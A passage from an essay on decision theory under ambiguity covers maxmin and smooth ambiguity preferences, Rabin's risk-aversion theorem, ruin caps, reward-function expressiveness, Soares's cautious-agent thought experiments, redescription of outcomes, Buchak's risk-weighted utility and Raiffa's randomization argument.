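The proof assumes that the same probabilities apply to both choices, so it doesn't cover an agent who suspects that someone filled the urn to beat whichever bet she makes. Taken alone, each choice makes sense to some Bayesian, in line with Kuzmics's result. A Bayesian can even make both choices if the same ball settles both bets. A bet on red and a bet on black or yellow then pay exactly $100 between them whatever the colour, which appeals to anyone who dislikes risk. But no Bayesian can have both preferences about bets that stand alone.

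### How the axioms produce a set and a minimum

Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 theorem describes agents who can have the usual preferences. As in Strzalecki's setting, an act gives the agent a lottery with known odds in each state. Their axioms are:

- Weak order: the agent can compare any two acts, and her rankings are transitive.
- Certainty independence: if she prefers f to g, she still does after mixing each of them, in the same proportion, with a lottery that is the same in every state.
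- Continuity: if she prefers f to g and g to h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and another is worse.
- Monotonicity: if f gives her something at least as good as g does in every state, she likes f at least as much.
- Uncertainty aversion: if she rates two acts equally, she likes a mixture of them at least as much as either.

A sixth axiom, that she isn't indifferent between all acts, ensures that her preferences determine the set of distributions uniquely.

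Under the ordinary independence axiom, an agent who prefers f to g must still prefer f after both are mixed with any third act. Suppose a fair coin gives the agent her original bet, on red or black, if it lands heads, and a bet on yellow if it lands tails. Her overall chance of winning is then exactly 1/3 if her original bet was on black, but anywhere from 1/6 to 1/2 if it was on red. An agent who cares about the worst case therefore prefers red before the mixing and black after it. Gilboa and Schmeidler objected that the ordinary axiom "ignores the phenomenon of hedging". Their version permits mixing only with an act that pays the same in every state, which can't hedge anything.

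Certainty independence is stronger than the axiom Strzalecki used for multiplier preferences. Both require a preference between two acts, each mixed with the same lottery, to hold when that lottery is replaced by another, but certainty independence also requires it to hold when the mixing proportion changes. So a maxmin agent who refuses a bet refuses it at every size, whereas a multiplier agent may accept a small version of it.

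The proof begins with lotteries whose odds are known, for which certainty independence is the same as ordinary independence, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives a utility function. Every act is exactly as good as some such lottery, so we can use that lottery's utility as the act's value. Certainty independence then implies that adding an amount to the agent's utility in every state adds the same amount to the act's value, and that doubling her utility in every state doubles the act's value. Uncertainty aversion implies that the acts at least as good as any given act form a convex set.

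We can derive the minimum from the kind of drawing we used for the minimax theorem. We plot each act as a point whose coordinates are its utilities in the different states. Through any act b, we can draw a line with all the better acts on one side. The line's coefficients, scaled to add up to 1, form a probability distribution. Under this distribution, b's expected utility equals its value, and every other act's expected utility is at least that act's value. If we collect the distributions for all the acts into a set C, the value of each act is its lowest expected utility over C.

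*Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (2000) shows with a graph that, when there are two states, the acts a cautious agent finds as good as a given sure thing lie on a bent line. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. To value an act, the agent uses 0.4 as the chance of heads if the act pays more on heads, and 0.6 if it pays more on tails. This changes the line's slope at the point where the act pays the same on both. For an expected-utility maximiser, the line is straight when we measure payoffs in utility.

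Since C comes from the agent's preferences, it needn't contain every distribution that fits her evidence. Ellsberg proposed that people average an act's expected utility under their best estimate with its lowest expected utility. If the best estimate is 30 balls of each colour and the two parts have equal weight, the bet on black is worth as much as a 1/6 chance of winning. Maxmin over urns with 15 to 45 black balls gives the same value. Another rule, Choquet expected utility, uses weights for events that needn't add up as probabilities do. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, black and yellow have a weight of 1/9 each, but "black or yellow" has a weight of 2/3. This gives the same result as maxmin over urns with 10 to 50 black balls. These agents have the same information about the urn, so the differences between their sets reflect how cautious they are, and we can't read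 C simply as a list of what an agent believes possible.

### A second utility function

In 2005, Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a rule that does put this caution into a utility function, but not one over outcomes. Their agent gives a probability μ(p) to each distribution p that might be the right one. She works out an act's expected utility under each p, applies a second function φ to the results, and averages them:

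V(f) = Σ μ(p) · φ(E_p[u(f)]), summed over the distributions p.

If φ is a straight line, she is an ordinary Bayesian who averages the distributions. If its slope diminishes, she gives more weight to distributions under which her expected utility is low. Economists call these smooth ambiguity preferences.

For example, suppose she thinks the urn is equally likely to have no black balls or no yellow balls. Let winning have utility 1 and losing have utility 0, and let φ be the square root function.

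| Bet | Expected utility if no black | Expected utility if no yellow | Average square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.58 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 | 0.41 |
| Red or yellow | 1 | 1/3 | 0.79 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.82 |

She has both of the usual preferences, and the curve can represent them because we apply it to chances of winning, such as 1/3 and 2/3. A utility function for money applies only to the outcomes, $0 and $100. This example would support Soares's view only if the chance of winning counted as part of the outcome.

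Klibanoff and colleagues measure φ separately by using the agent's preferences between bets on which distribution is correct. This is easy with an urn, since someone can open it and count, but much harder with the stock market, where nobody will ever reveal the true distribution.

Smooth preferences also differ from maxmin in how they treat small stakes. Suppose an agent thinks a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, and her φ is exponential. If she is only just cautious enough to refuse to pay $50 for a bet that returns $110 on heads, she values the same bet at 50 cents for a $1.10 return at 4.9 cents, just under its expected profit of 5 cents. The maxmin agent refuses both bets. As φ becomes more sharply curved, the smooth agent's preferences approach those of a maxmin agent who considers every distribution with positive probability under μ.

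### Refusing small bets and taking the pair

Curvature can make more of a difference in the case of the two 50-cent coin bets, because the options don't all lead to the same two prizes. A utility function can in principle be steep enough below the agent's present wealth to make her refuse each bet alone and accept the pair, but it would have to be absurdly steep, as the earlier argument from Rabin's theorem showed.

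*Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (Rabin, 2000) lists many more consequences of the theorem. They hold for any utility function that increases with wealth and never becomes steeper.

| If she always refuses an even chance to | she also refuses an even chance to |
|---|---|
| lose $10 or gain $10.10 | lose $1,000 or gain any sum |
| lose $100 or gain $101 | lose $10,000 or gain any sum |
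| lose $100 or gain $105 | lose $2,000 or gain any sum |
| lose $1,000 or gain $1,050 | lose $20,000 or gain any sum |

The reasoning about the coin also explains why no prize is large enough. Suppose she refuses an even chance to lose $10 or gain $11 at every level of wealth. Then the next $11 is worth no more to her than the last $10, and each further $11 is worth at most 10/11 as much as the $11 before it.

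All the dollars she could ever gain are then together worth at most 110 times the average value of one of her last ten dollars. Dollars become more valuable as she gets poorer, and her last $100 are together worth at least 116 times that average. She therefore refuses a bet with even chances of losing $100 and gaining any sum, however large.

Rabin shows that the problem is nearly as bad even if we don't assume that she refuses the small bet at levels of wealth she will never reach. If she refuses an even chance to lose $100 or gain $105 whenever she has less than $350,000, then at $340,000 she refuses an even chance to lose $4,000 or gain $635,670.

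Paul Samuelson proved in 1963 that an expected-utility maximiser who refuses a bet over a wide enough range of wealth must also refuse any number of independent copies of it. A colleague had turned down an even chance to lose $100 or gain $200, so by this theorem he should also turn down 100 such bets together. Those bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and, as Rabin notes, only a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing any money. The curvature of her utility function can justify accepting the two coin bets together only because one of them must win when the other loses.

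Some defenders of expected utility reply that these results concern the utility of total wealth, and that an agent could instead have utilities for gains and losses. Rabin favours one such explanation, loss aversion, in which losses matter more than equal gains. If a lost cent counts twice as much as a gained one, the heads bet is worth 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 2 × 50 = −20, so the agent refuses it, but she accepts the pair because it gains her 10 cents for certain. No single utility function for total wealth represents her, because her utility function bends at her current wealth, and the bend moves whenever that wealth changes. Loss aversion also can't explain the urn preferences, because those bets still pay only two prizes.

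### Caps on the chance of ruin

Many safety rules limit the probability of a disaster instead of weighing it against gains. Suppose an agent rejects any act with more than a 1% chance of ruin, and picks from the rest the act with the largest expected gain, not counting the loss from ruin. The agent can choose act A, act B, or a 50-50 mixture of either with a lottery C, which has a 2% chance of ruin and an expected gain of 4.

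| Act | Chance of ruin | Expected gain | Within the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10 | Yes |
| B | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Half A, half C | 1.5% | 7 | No |
| Half B, half C | 1% | 3 | Yes |

She prefers A to B, but prefers the mixture with B to the mixture with A. This violates independence, so no utility function over outcomes represents her preferences.

To check this, suppose we replace the cap with a penalty of k units of gain for each percentage point of ruin. She prefers A to B only if 10 − k is greater than 2, so k must be below 8. But she prefers the mixture with B only if 3 − k is greater than 7 − 1.5k, so k must be above 8. Under the cap, she gives up nothing to avoid the first percentage point of ruin but would give up any gain to avoid the next half point.

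I find it hard to see why a reasonable agent would have such preferences for their own sake. The cap doesn't even keep her safe in the long run, since 100 independent acts that each carry a 1% chance of ruin give her a 63% chance of being ruined. A cap can still be useful to a regulator, who can enforce it without getting everyone to agree on how bad a disaster would be. But it is a much weaker objection to expected utility than Ellsberg's urn.

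### Absolute priority for safety

A stricter agent always picks the act with the lowest chance of ruin, and considers gains only to break ties. Her preferences satisfy independence because mixing two acts with the same lottery in the same proportion doesn't change which has the lower chance of ruin, or whether they are tied.

They violate continuity instead. Suppose she prefers a gain of 10 to a gain of 2, and prefers either to ruin. Continuity requires that some gamble between a gain of 10 and ruin be exactly as good as a certain gain of 2. No gamble meets this condition for her, because even a one in a trillion chance of ruin makes the gamble worse than the certain gain. An expected-utility maximiser who sets the utility of ruin at minus a million accepts the gamble if the chance of ruin is below about 8 in a million. If the utility of ruin is minus a billion, the threshold is about 8 in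 a billion. With any finite penalty, the maximiser would still accept some chance of ruin.

An infinite penalty is no better, because every act with any chance of ruin then has an expected utility of minus infinity, and she can't prefer a 1% chance of ruin to a 99% chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions utilities that are lists of numbers, which the agent compares one entry at a time. A list with safety first and gains second represents her preferences exactly, but it isn't the single number that Soares had in mind.

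In practice, a large finite penalty for ruin can come very close to giving absolute priority to avoiding it. If the gains on offer differ by at most 8 units, and any two unequal chances of ruin differ by at least one in a million, a penalty somewhat above 8 million always gives the same choice as absolute priority. The finite penalty also avoids a serious defect of the strict rule. Under that rule, gains would almost never matter, because almost every action carries some tiny chance of ruin and those chances are hardly ever exactly equal.

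She could avoid this by treating very small chances as zero, as some philosophers recommend for other problems with extreme values. But then, as with the cap, mixing two acts with the same risky lottery can reverse her preference by pushing one over the threshold and leaving the other below it.

### Reward functions

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise its expected total reward, often with later rewards discounted. The reward function is usually Markov, meaning that the reward at each step depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. Such a reward function is more restrictive than a utility function over whole histories, because the utility of a history has to be a sum of these separate rewards.

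David Abel and colleagues proved in 2021 that some simple tasks have no such reward function. For example, suppose a robot passes two junctions every day, and we want it to turn the same way at both, with left and right equally good. If the rewards at the two junctions add up, "left, left" and "right, right" together earn as much as "left, right" and "right, left" together. So the two matching routes can't both be better than the two mismatched ones. Abel and colleagues also gave efficient algorithms that, for certain kinds of task, find a suitable reward function or show that none exists.

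Michael Bowling and colleagues showed in 2023 that a reward function can represent preferences if and only if they satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and one further axiom about time. Roughly, under the further axiom, an earlier event may change how much the agent cares about later differences, but only by a constant factor. A cap on the probability of ruin violates independence, and absolute priority for safety violates continuity, so no reward function represents either exactly.

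In the same year, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate proved that Markov rewards can't express most tasks that have several objectives, call for risk aversion, or depend on what the agent could have done as well as on what it did. Rohan Subramani and colleagues later compared 17 ways of specifying an objective and argued that none was both the most expressive and easy to optimise.

Some of these failures don't count against expected utility, because the reward function only lacked information about the past. A robot that remembers how it turned at the first junction can receive a reward at the second for turning the same way. A program that keeps a running total of its gains can receive a single reward at the end equal to the square root of the total, which makes it risk-averse in the ordinary way. But the cap on ruin and absolute priority violate the axioms however much the program remembers.

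## Thought experiments with cautious agents, and redescribed outcomes

No utility function for money produces the usual preferences about Ellsberg's urn, but Soares thinks an expected-utility maximiser can have those preferences if it holds unusual beliefs or cares about something besides money. *Knightian uncertainty* discusses two imaginary agents of this kind, Paranoid Perry and Cautious Caul. Both choose just as a maxmin agent does, and Soares thinks both are unreasonable. He concludes that the maxmin rule is unreasonable too, since it suits only someone with Perry's beliefs or Caul's values.

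### Perry and Caul

Perry believes that after it chooses, nature always settles everything ambiguous in the way that is worst for Perry. That is, Perry is certain of the response function that assigns each act its worst distribution in the set C. It won't bet on a black ball because it thinks nature would then fill the urn with yellow ones.

Caul believes that every distribution in the set describes a real part of the world, with a copy of Caul in it. It cares only about the copy with the worst odds, and its choice determines which copy that is. If Caul bets on black, it cares about the copy whose urn has no black balls. If it bets on red or yellow, it cares about the copy whose urn has no yellow balls. For Caul, the outcome of an act is the lowest expected payoff the act has anywhere, so it maximises expected utility by choosing the act whose lowest expected payoff is highest.

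Soares uses a tennis match to show how odd these agents are. One player would beat the other 99 times in 100, but the agent has no idea which is which. It can bet $1 on either player at odds of 2 to 1. A Bayesian who thinks each player is equally likely to be the better one expects to gain 50 cents. Perry refuses because it is sure that whichever player it picks will be the weaker one, which would mean an expected loss of 97 cents. Since the players' abilities were fixed long before the offer, Perry has to believe that nature can foresee its choice or change the past. Caul refuses because it cares only about the world in which its player is weaker. At odds of 100 to 1, both accept, because a bet on even the weaker player then has an expected gain of 1 cent.

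Soares then supposes that the match is over and a trusted friend has given the agent a complicated logical sentence that is true if and only if a player called Anabel won. The agent hasn't worked out whether the sentence is true, so it thinks its credence should be either 0 or 1. If it applies the maxmin rule to those two credences, it refuses to bet on either player, even at odds of a billion to one.

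That refusal is absurd, but the agent can avoid it by tossing a fair coin to decide which player to back. Its chance of backing the winner is then one half whoever won, so even the original 2 to 1 offer is worth 50 cents under every distribution in the set. Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent values mixtures this way and accepts, provided it can commit to the bet before the coin lands. Perry refuses only if it thinks nature also sees the toss, an extreme belief that the maxmin rule doesn't require.

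Perry and Caul always make the same decisions only because Perry is certain that nature is hostile. One commenter thought their matching decisions made the difference between them purely philosophical. But suppose Perry were only 99% sure, and named a player before each of several such matches without betting. A correct pick has a 1% chance if nature is hostile and 50% if it isn't, so two correct picks would lower Perry's credence that nature is hostile to about 4%. Caul would still refuse to bet, because evidence about nature's intentions doesn't change which copy it cares about.

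### The Game of Drawers

Soares's main thought experiment is meant to show that the maxmin rule doesn't even make an agent cautious. The agent faces one of two boxes, without knowing which, and has to choose drawer A or drawer B.

| Box | Drawer A | Average of drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of gaining $99,300 | $3 | $2 for certain |
| Box 2 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of gaining $99,500 | $5 | $10 for certain |

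The agent trusts the odds inside the drawers, but the choice of box is ambiguous. Soares expects most people to choose drawer B. A maxmin agent that values every dollar equally chooses drawer A, because the lowest average payoff is $3 for A and $2 for B. It loses $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100. Soares says that an agent following this rule guards too much against one kind of uncertainty and gambles on the rest as freely as a Bayesian would.

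A Bayesian who values every dollar equally would choose drawer B here, unless she was more than 5/6 sure that she faced Box 1, in which case she would choose drawer A too. The recklessness therefore comes from valuing every dollar equally, which neither a Bayesian nor a maxmin agent has to do. Suppose the agent has $10,000 and logarithmic utility, so that every doubling of its wealth is worth the same. Drawer B is then better in both boxes, so the agent chooses it under either rule.

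The game also counts against only those worst-case rules that take the minimum over one part of the uncertainty while trusting the rest completely, and even then only if the agent values money in an implausible way. Plain maximin picks drawer B, whose worst result is a gain of $2. Maxmin expected utility also picks B if the agent is even slightly unsure of the odds inside the drawers. If the chance of losing could be 99.01%, the lowest average for drawer A falls from $3 to about −$7.

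Soares would reply that the agent can't take the minimum over every possibility, because there is always some chance that it is badly wrong about how the world works and that something terrible will follow whatever it does. The agent has to leave such possibilities out, and Soares thinks any cutoff it chooses will be arbitrary. One commenter suggested a non-arbitrary cutoff, which counts uncertainty as Knightian if the bookie might already know the answer. This is sensible, but it turns the special caution into suspicion of the bookie, which a Bayesian can have without a new rule.

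### The thousand-sided die

Soares claims that caution belongs in the conversion from money to utility. In his example, an agent rolls a fair thousand-sided die and can either take $100 whatever happens, or take $101 on every roll except a 1, when it has to pay $898. The second option is worth a tenth of a cent more on average. (Soares gives the difference as $1, which is the total over all thousand sides.) He would take the certain $100, because the possible loss of $898 outweighs the likely extra dollar. If the amounts were in utility instead of dollars, he would choose the second option "in a heartbeat", since they would already include any pain, regret or dislike of losing.

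The money version is easy for him to explain. An agent with logarithmic utility prefers the certain $100 unless it has about half a million dollars or more, so ordinary curvature in the utility function accounts for the choice.

The version in utilities is harder to assess, because it depends on what utilities are. Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, distinguishes two views. For a constructivist, utility is the quantity whose average the agent maximises. In that case, Soares's choice is correct by definition, but an agent whose preferences break the axioms has no such quantity, so she can't have put the label "utility" on the wrong thing. For a realist, utility measures how much the agent values each outcome, and we could in principle discover it without looking at her choices between gambles. Everyone then has utilities, but the claim that everyone should maximise their average utility needs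 an argument, which the die example doesn't provide.

One commenter on Soares's posts held that a Bayesian who is offered an ordinary bet should either accept it or, since the offer itself is evidence, change her beliefs until the bet looks unprofitable. Another pointed out that a con artist could exploit this by offering a bet he would lose if she accepted. He expects her to change her beliefs and refuse, so he misleads her at little risk to himself.

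The other point came from programming. One algorithm usually responds in 120 milliseconds but very occasionally takes 20 seconds, with an average of 125 milliseconds. Programmers would generally prefer a steadier one that averages 150 milliseconds and never takes more than 200. Someone replied that a 20-second delay can break everything that relies on the program, and that a utility function can account for this. But people like consistency even when nothing would break, perhaps because it makes their other decisions easier to plan. An ideal reasoner could include all those decisions in her calculation, but people can't, so they have a practical reason to look at the worst case. Soares accepts the maxmin rule as a rule of thumb for people who find it useful.

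### Putting more into the outcomes

Caul counts as an expected-utility maximiser only because its utilities depend on the act as well as the payoff. Many philosophers defend the preferences of real people in a similar way, by redescribing the outcomes. The economist Maurice Allais published the standard test case in 1953. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a version with an urn of 80 red balls, 19 green and 1 blue.

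| Bet | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £0 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| B | £0 | £1,200 | £0 |
| C | £1,000 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| D | £1,000 | £1,200 | £0 |

Many people prefer B to A, because they will probably get nothing either way and B has the larger prize. But they prefer C to D, because C guarantees them £1,000. The two bets in each pair pay the same if a red ball is drawn, so these preferences violate the sure-thing principle. No utility function for money fits them, even though the agent knows all the odds.

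One defence is that someone who chooses D and draws the blue ball gets £0 and a good deal of frustration, because she could have had £1,000 for certain. Someone who chooses B expected to get nothing anyway. If we count "£0 and frustration" as a separate outcome with a lower utility, the agent can have both preferences and still maximise expected utility. The frustration may have to be severe, though. D pays £28 more than C on average, and she draws the blue ball only one time in a hundred. If every pound is worth the same to her, the frustration must be worse than losing £2,800. It can be milder if each of the last £200 is worth less to her than the pounds before.

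Frustration can't be the whole explanation. Suppose the agent is near death, the draw will take place after she dies, and the money will go to her children, who will never hear about the bet. She may still prefer C to D. The textbook therefore adds the risk itself to the outcome, which becomes "£0 after taking an avoidable risk". It does the same with the economist Mark Machina's example of a mother who has one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin for it than give it to either child. If the only outcomes are "Abbie gets the treat" and "Ben gets the treat", no expected-utility maximiser can prefer the toss to both alternatives. The toss can have the highest expected utility if "Ben gets the treat after a fair toss" is a separate outcome.

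### Limits on redescription

We can defend any behaviour in this way. If we give a utility of 1 to every outcome that includes what an agent actually does, and 0 to every other outcome, she maximises expected utility. This works even if she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because "A instead of B" and "A instead of C" now count as different outcomes. Soares's claim that anyone who seems to need another rule has misplaced the label "utility" then can't be refuted, but only because it no longer rules out any behaviour.

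*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* replies that many good scientific theories make no predictions without further assumptions. We know that players in a world chess championship want to win, so we can tell when one of them has chosen badly. This is a good reply when we have independent evidence of what the agent wants. It helps less with Ellsberg's urn, where the dispute is about whether people want something other than money.

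In his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*, the philosopher John Broome proposed that we may treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. This limit allows many sensible redescriptions. For example, a polite guest who never takes the largest slice of cake will take the medium slice when there is a large one, but not when the only other slice is small. Her preferences seem inconsistent until we distinguish taking the medium slice from taking the largest slice on the plate. The economist Amartya Sen made cases like this well known, and *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) examines how redescription handles them, as well as Allais's and Ellsberg's cases. Broome's limit also allows the mother to care about fairness, but it doesn't allow an agent to excuse inconsistent choices by caring whether she won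 on a Tuesday.

Redescribing outcomes doesn't settle the dispute about ambiguity. Someone who thinks it rational to mind a loss more when the odds were unknown will draw up a different table of outcomes from someone who thinks it irrational and calls the usual choices a mistake. We therefore have to decide which preferences are rational before we can apply the axioms, although the axioms were supposed to help us decide that.

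Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, argue that redescription fails even when the feelings it adds are reasonable. They call it logically trivial because, once the loss under D is a separate outcome, the axioms no longer connect the choice between C and D with the choice between A and B. Expected utility theory then permits the usual pair of choices without explaining it. They also object that people who use this defence add feelings only where they need them. Someone who chooses D and draws a red ball may be disappointed to get £1,000 rather than £1,200, but people who use the defence rarely include this disappointment in the table.

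Mongin and Baccelli's best argument splits the draw into two stages. In the urn above, the agent would first learn whether the ball is red and, if it isn't, then learn whether it is green or blue. Once she knows the ball isn't red, B and D both give her a 95% chance of £1,200 and a 5% chance of nothing, and in either case the option she rejected would have given her £1,000 for certain. If the ball is blue, she therefore has the same reason to be frustrated whether she chose B or D, but the redescription requires her to be more frustrated after D. Mongin and Baccelli conclude that a defender must drop either the redescription or the assumption that splitting a lottery into stages makes no difference, which is part of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory.

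This is convincing for feelings that depend on how the draw turns out, but it doesn't work against someone who wants to avoid taking a risk when a safe option is available, since C is safe and neither A nor B is.

### Valuing chances

We can also write the chance of winning into the outcome. The smooth agent in the earlier urn example had the usual preferences because she applied a square root to her chances of winning. Bradley (2014), in *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances*, interprets a curve like this as an ordinary utility function for chances, which he treats as goods in themselves. Going from no chance to a chance of 1/3 is then worth more than going from 1/3 to 2/3, and losing after having a chance of 1/3 is a better outcome than losing after having no chance.

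Bradley borrows an example from the economist Edi Karni to show that people can reasonably care about chances in this way. A mountaineer finds a climb worthless if it carries no danger, and foolish if it carries too much. She doesn't want to be hurt, but some chance of being hurt makes the climb worth more to her.

Bradley's explanation predicts different choices from a plain dislike of unknown odds when the bets are about losses. Suppose each bet on the urn loses $100 where it used to win $100, and the urn is equally likely to have no black balls or no yellow ones. An agent who dislikes unknown odds still prefers the bet on red, with its known 1/3 chance of losing. With Bradley's square root, the bet on red has a value of −0.58, while the bet on black, which has a chance of either 0 or 2/3 of losing, averages −0.41, so Bradley's agent prefers the unknown odds. Bradley cites some experiments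 that found this reversal and others that found little preference either way.

Bradley's defence requires us to give up part of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, on which a half chance of a good is worth half as much as the good. He says we can't accept both their theory and Savage's and also call the usual urn choices rational. His defence keeps Soares's slogan that caution goes into the utility numbers, but it undermines Soares's use of the die, because an agent who values chances as Bradley allows needn't be neutral about known chances of gaining or losing utility.

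Mongin and Baccelli add to each payoff the chance of drawing the colour that led to it, whereas Bradley adds the agent's chance of winning her bet. On their description, the bets on red and on black again have the same outcome if the ball is yellow, so the sure-thing principle applies and the usual choices violate it. They consider this description more natural because the added information doesn't depend on which bet she made. But an agent who cares about chances presumably cares about her own chance of winning, and Bradley's description fits that motive better. Still, Mongin and Baccelli's version shows that the defence works only if each outcome records a fact about the whole bet.

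### A separate attitude to risk

Buchak calls such facts "global" properties and argues that redescription is the wrong way to handle them. One of her examples is Bob. Like the coffee drinker who would enjoy a second cup just as much, he values a second $50 as much as the first, but he won't give up a guaranteed $50 for an even chance of $100 or nothing.

Buchak thinks an agent has to make three judgements: how much she values each outcome, how likely each one is, and how far she will accept a risk of something worse for a chance of something better. Expected utility theory gives everyone the same answer to the last question. For a gamble with two outcomes, we can write expected utility as the utility of the worse outcome plus the possible improvement, weighted by its probability p. Buchak replaces p with r(p), where r is the agent's risk function:

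value = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)].

If r(p) is p² and Bob values every dollar equally, the even chance of $100 is worth $25 to him. With more than two outcomes, each step up from the worst outcome is weighted by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. The same r gives Allais's preferences without any appeal to frustration, since B is worth £43 and A £40, while C is worth £1,000 and D £987.

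A risk function also explains caution over small sums better than a curved utility function does. If r(1/2) is 0.45, an agent who values every cent equally refuses to risk 50 cents to gain 60 on a fair coin. Rabin's argument doesn't apply to her. She refuses the bet however much it is scaled up or down, but would risk $1,000 for any gain above about $1,222.

In *What is Risk Aversion?* (2016), Orri Stefánsson and Bradley agree with Buchak that a curved utility function misdescribes people like Bob, but they raise two objections to her risk function. First, it can't explain the usual choices about known and unknown odds, since an agent who gives heads a probability of one half on both coins has to value the two bets equally. Some philosophers would count that in Buchak's favour, because they think Allais's preferences are rational and Ellsberg's aren't. Second, they dispute Buchak's claim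 that the risk function "corresponds neither to beliefs nor desires". Bob wants his winnings spread evenly over the possibilities and arranges his affairs that way if he can, which looks very much like a desire. Stefánsson and Bradley therefore attach utilities to facts about chances, such as there being a 50% chance of getting $100, and treat different attitudes to risk as different desires about those facts.

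The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz also prefers to keep the simple expected-utility rule and restrict the utility function. He notes that Richard Pettigrew has restated Buchak's model in this form. Mongin and Baccelli think this approach would be "utterly unpractical" for regret and disappointment, and Schwarz grants that they may be right for some purposes. If both versions predict the same choices, whether we say Bob has a separate risk function or unusual utilities matters little in practice, though it matters more for the theorems that are supposed to justify expected utility.

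### Impossible acts

Savage's theorem applies to an agent who has preferences over every way of assigning outcomes to states, including, for each outcome, an act that gives it in every state. Such acts cause no difficulty when the outcomes are sums of money, but they do when an outcome is "losing after a risky choice". An act that gives this outcome in every state is certain to lose, so it isn't risky, and nobody could perform it. Similarly, no act can give "£0 despite a 99% chance of at least £1,000" in every state. Bradley says that Broome recognised this problem, which also affects fairness, because whether a lottery was fair depends on what would have happened in the states that didn't occur.

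Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method fails in the same way. To measure the mother's utilities, we would have to ask how she ranks a lottery between "Abbie gets the treat without a lottery" and "Ben gets the treat without a lottery". Such a lottery is contradictory, so we can't expect her to rank it.

We can still calculate expected utilities if we learn the numbers in some other way. But we lose the method of deriving them from preferences, along with the argument that anyone with consistent preferences must be maximising expected utility. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calls this "a genuine cost". The loss weakens Soares's position in particular, because the theorems are the main reason for thinking that a consistent agent has something we can label "utility", and they don't cover the outcomes he needs for an agent like Caul.

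In the 1960s, Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed a theory that avoids impossible acts. Their agent has preferences between propositions instead of lotteries. If two outcomes are each possible, the proposition that one or the other will happen is possible too, and its value is the average of theirs, weighted by their probabilities. Stefánsson and Bradley build on this theory partly because it avoids impossible acts.

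Jeffrey and Bolker's method usually can't separate an agent's beliefs from her values. Suppose an agent gives probability 1/2 each to a good outcome with utility 1/2 and a bad one with utility −1/2. According to the uniqueness result that Mongin and Baccelli restate, the same preferences fit an agent who gives the good outcome probability 3/4 and utility 1/3, and the bad one probability 1/4 and utility −1. So we can't tell from an agent's preferences whether her caution comes from thinking the bad outcome likelier or from thinking it worse. The ambiguity disappears if utilities have no upper or lower limit, which is an artificial assumption. It also disappears if we treat the agent's judgements of what is more likely as separate information, as James Joyce proposed, but then we no longer derive her beliefs from her preferences alone.

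### Beliefs that choices can't reveal

Caution that comes from beliefs faces a similar problem. The defender with one guard and two sites can treat the attacker's possible response functions as states and hold a prior over them, but her choices don't fully reveal that prior. Suppose one defender is sure that the attacker watches the guard, and another is sure that he doesn't.

| The attacker's response function | Prior if she is sure he watches | Prior if she is sure he doesn't |
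|---|---|---|
| Strike the large site regardless | 0 | 1/2 |
| Strike the small site regardless | 0 | 1/2 |
| Strike whichever site is unguarded | 1/2 | 0 |
| Strike whichever site is guarded | 1/2 | 0 |

Both defenders think that each site has an even chance of being struck, wherever the guard is, so each expects to lose 0.5 by guarding the large site and 1.5 by guarding the small one. Changing the values of the sites won't make their choices differ either, because the two defenders' expected losses will still match. With ten sites and one guard, there are ten billion response functions, but we can learn at most 90 numbers from a defender's choices of where to put the guard. These are nine probabilities for each of the guard's ten positions, since the tenth probability follows from the other nine.

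Savage's method would distinguish the two defenders by their preferences over acts that aren't available. In the state where the attacker always strikes the large site, one such act would lead to a strike on the small site while the guard is at the large one. That is as impossible as a certain loss after a risky choice. A side bet on the response function avoids the contradiction but would be hard to settle, like the bets of the defender's imaginary clone.

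The problem is less serious for belief than for utility, because the defender can choose well knowing only the probability of each strike given each position of the guard. The missing information matters when her options change. Suppose an informant can tell her the attacker's response function before she places the guard. This is worth 0.5 to the defender who is sure that he doesn't watch, because she could then guard the right site every time. It is worth nothing to the defender who is sure that he watches, because she can do no better than guard the large site, whether he strikes the guarded or the unguarded one. If the response function stays the same, she can also learn it over repeated attacks by moving the guard and seeing what he does.

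## Caution in sequences of choices

Howard Raiffa replied to Ellsberg in 1961 that anyone with a fair coin can turn unknown odds into known ones. Bade (2016), in *Dynamic Semi-Consistency*, retells the reply with an urn of ten balls, red and black in unknown proportion. A bettor wins a prize if she correctly guesses the colour of the ball drawn. Like most people, she would rather have a slightly smaller prize at known even odds. Raiffa advises her to toss a coin and bet on black if it lands heads and on red if it lands tails. This gives her an even chance of the full prize whatever the urn contains, which is better than an even chance of the smaller one.

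The advice works only if she judges the toss and the draw together. *Randomize at your own Risk*, a paper on how experimenters measure ambiguity aversion, adds that the uncertainty about the urn has to be resolved before the coin lands. If the coin lands first, say on heads, she is left with a bet on black at unknown odds. She preferred the smaller prize to that bet before the toss, and if she can still swap, she has the same reason to do so.

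### Preferring not to look

The coin of unknown bias raises the same problem. Its chance of heads, p, is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and each bet costs 50 cents and pays $1.10. Suppose the agent can have only one bet, and the toss of a separate, fair coin decides whether it is the heads bet or the tails bet. If she has to accept or refuse before the toss, accepting is worth

½ × (110p − 50) + ½ × (110(1 − p) − 50) = 5 cents.

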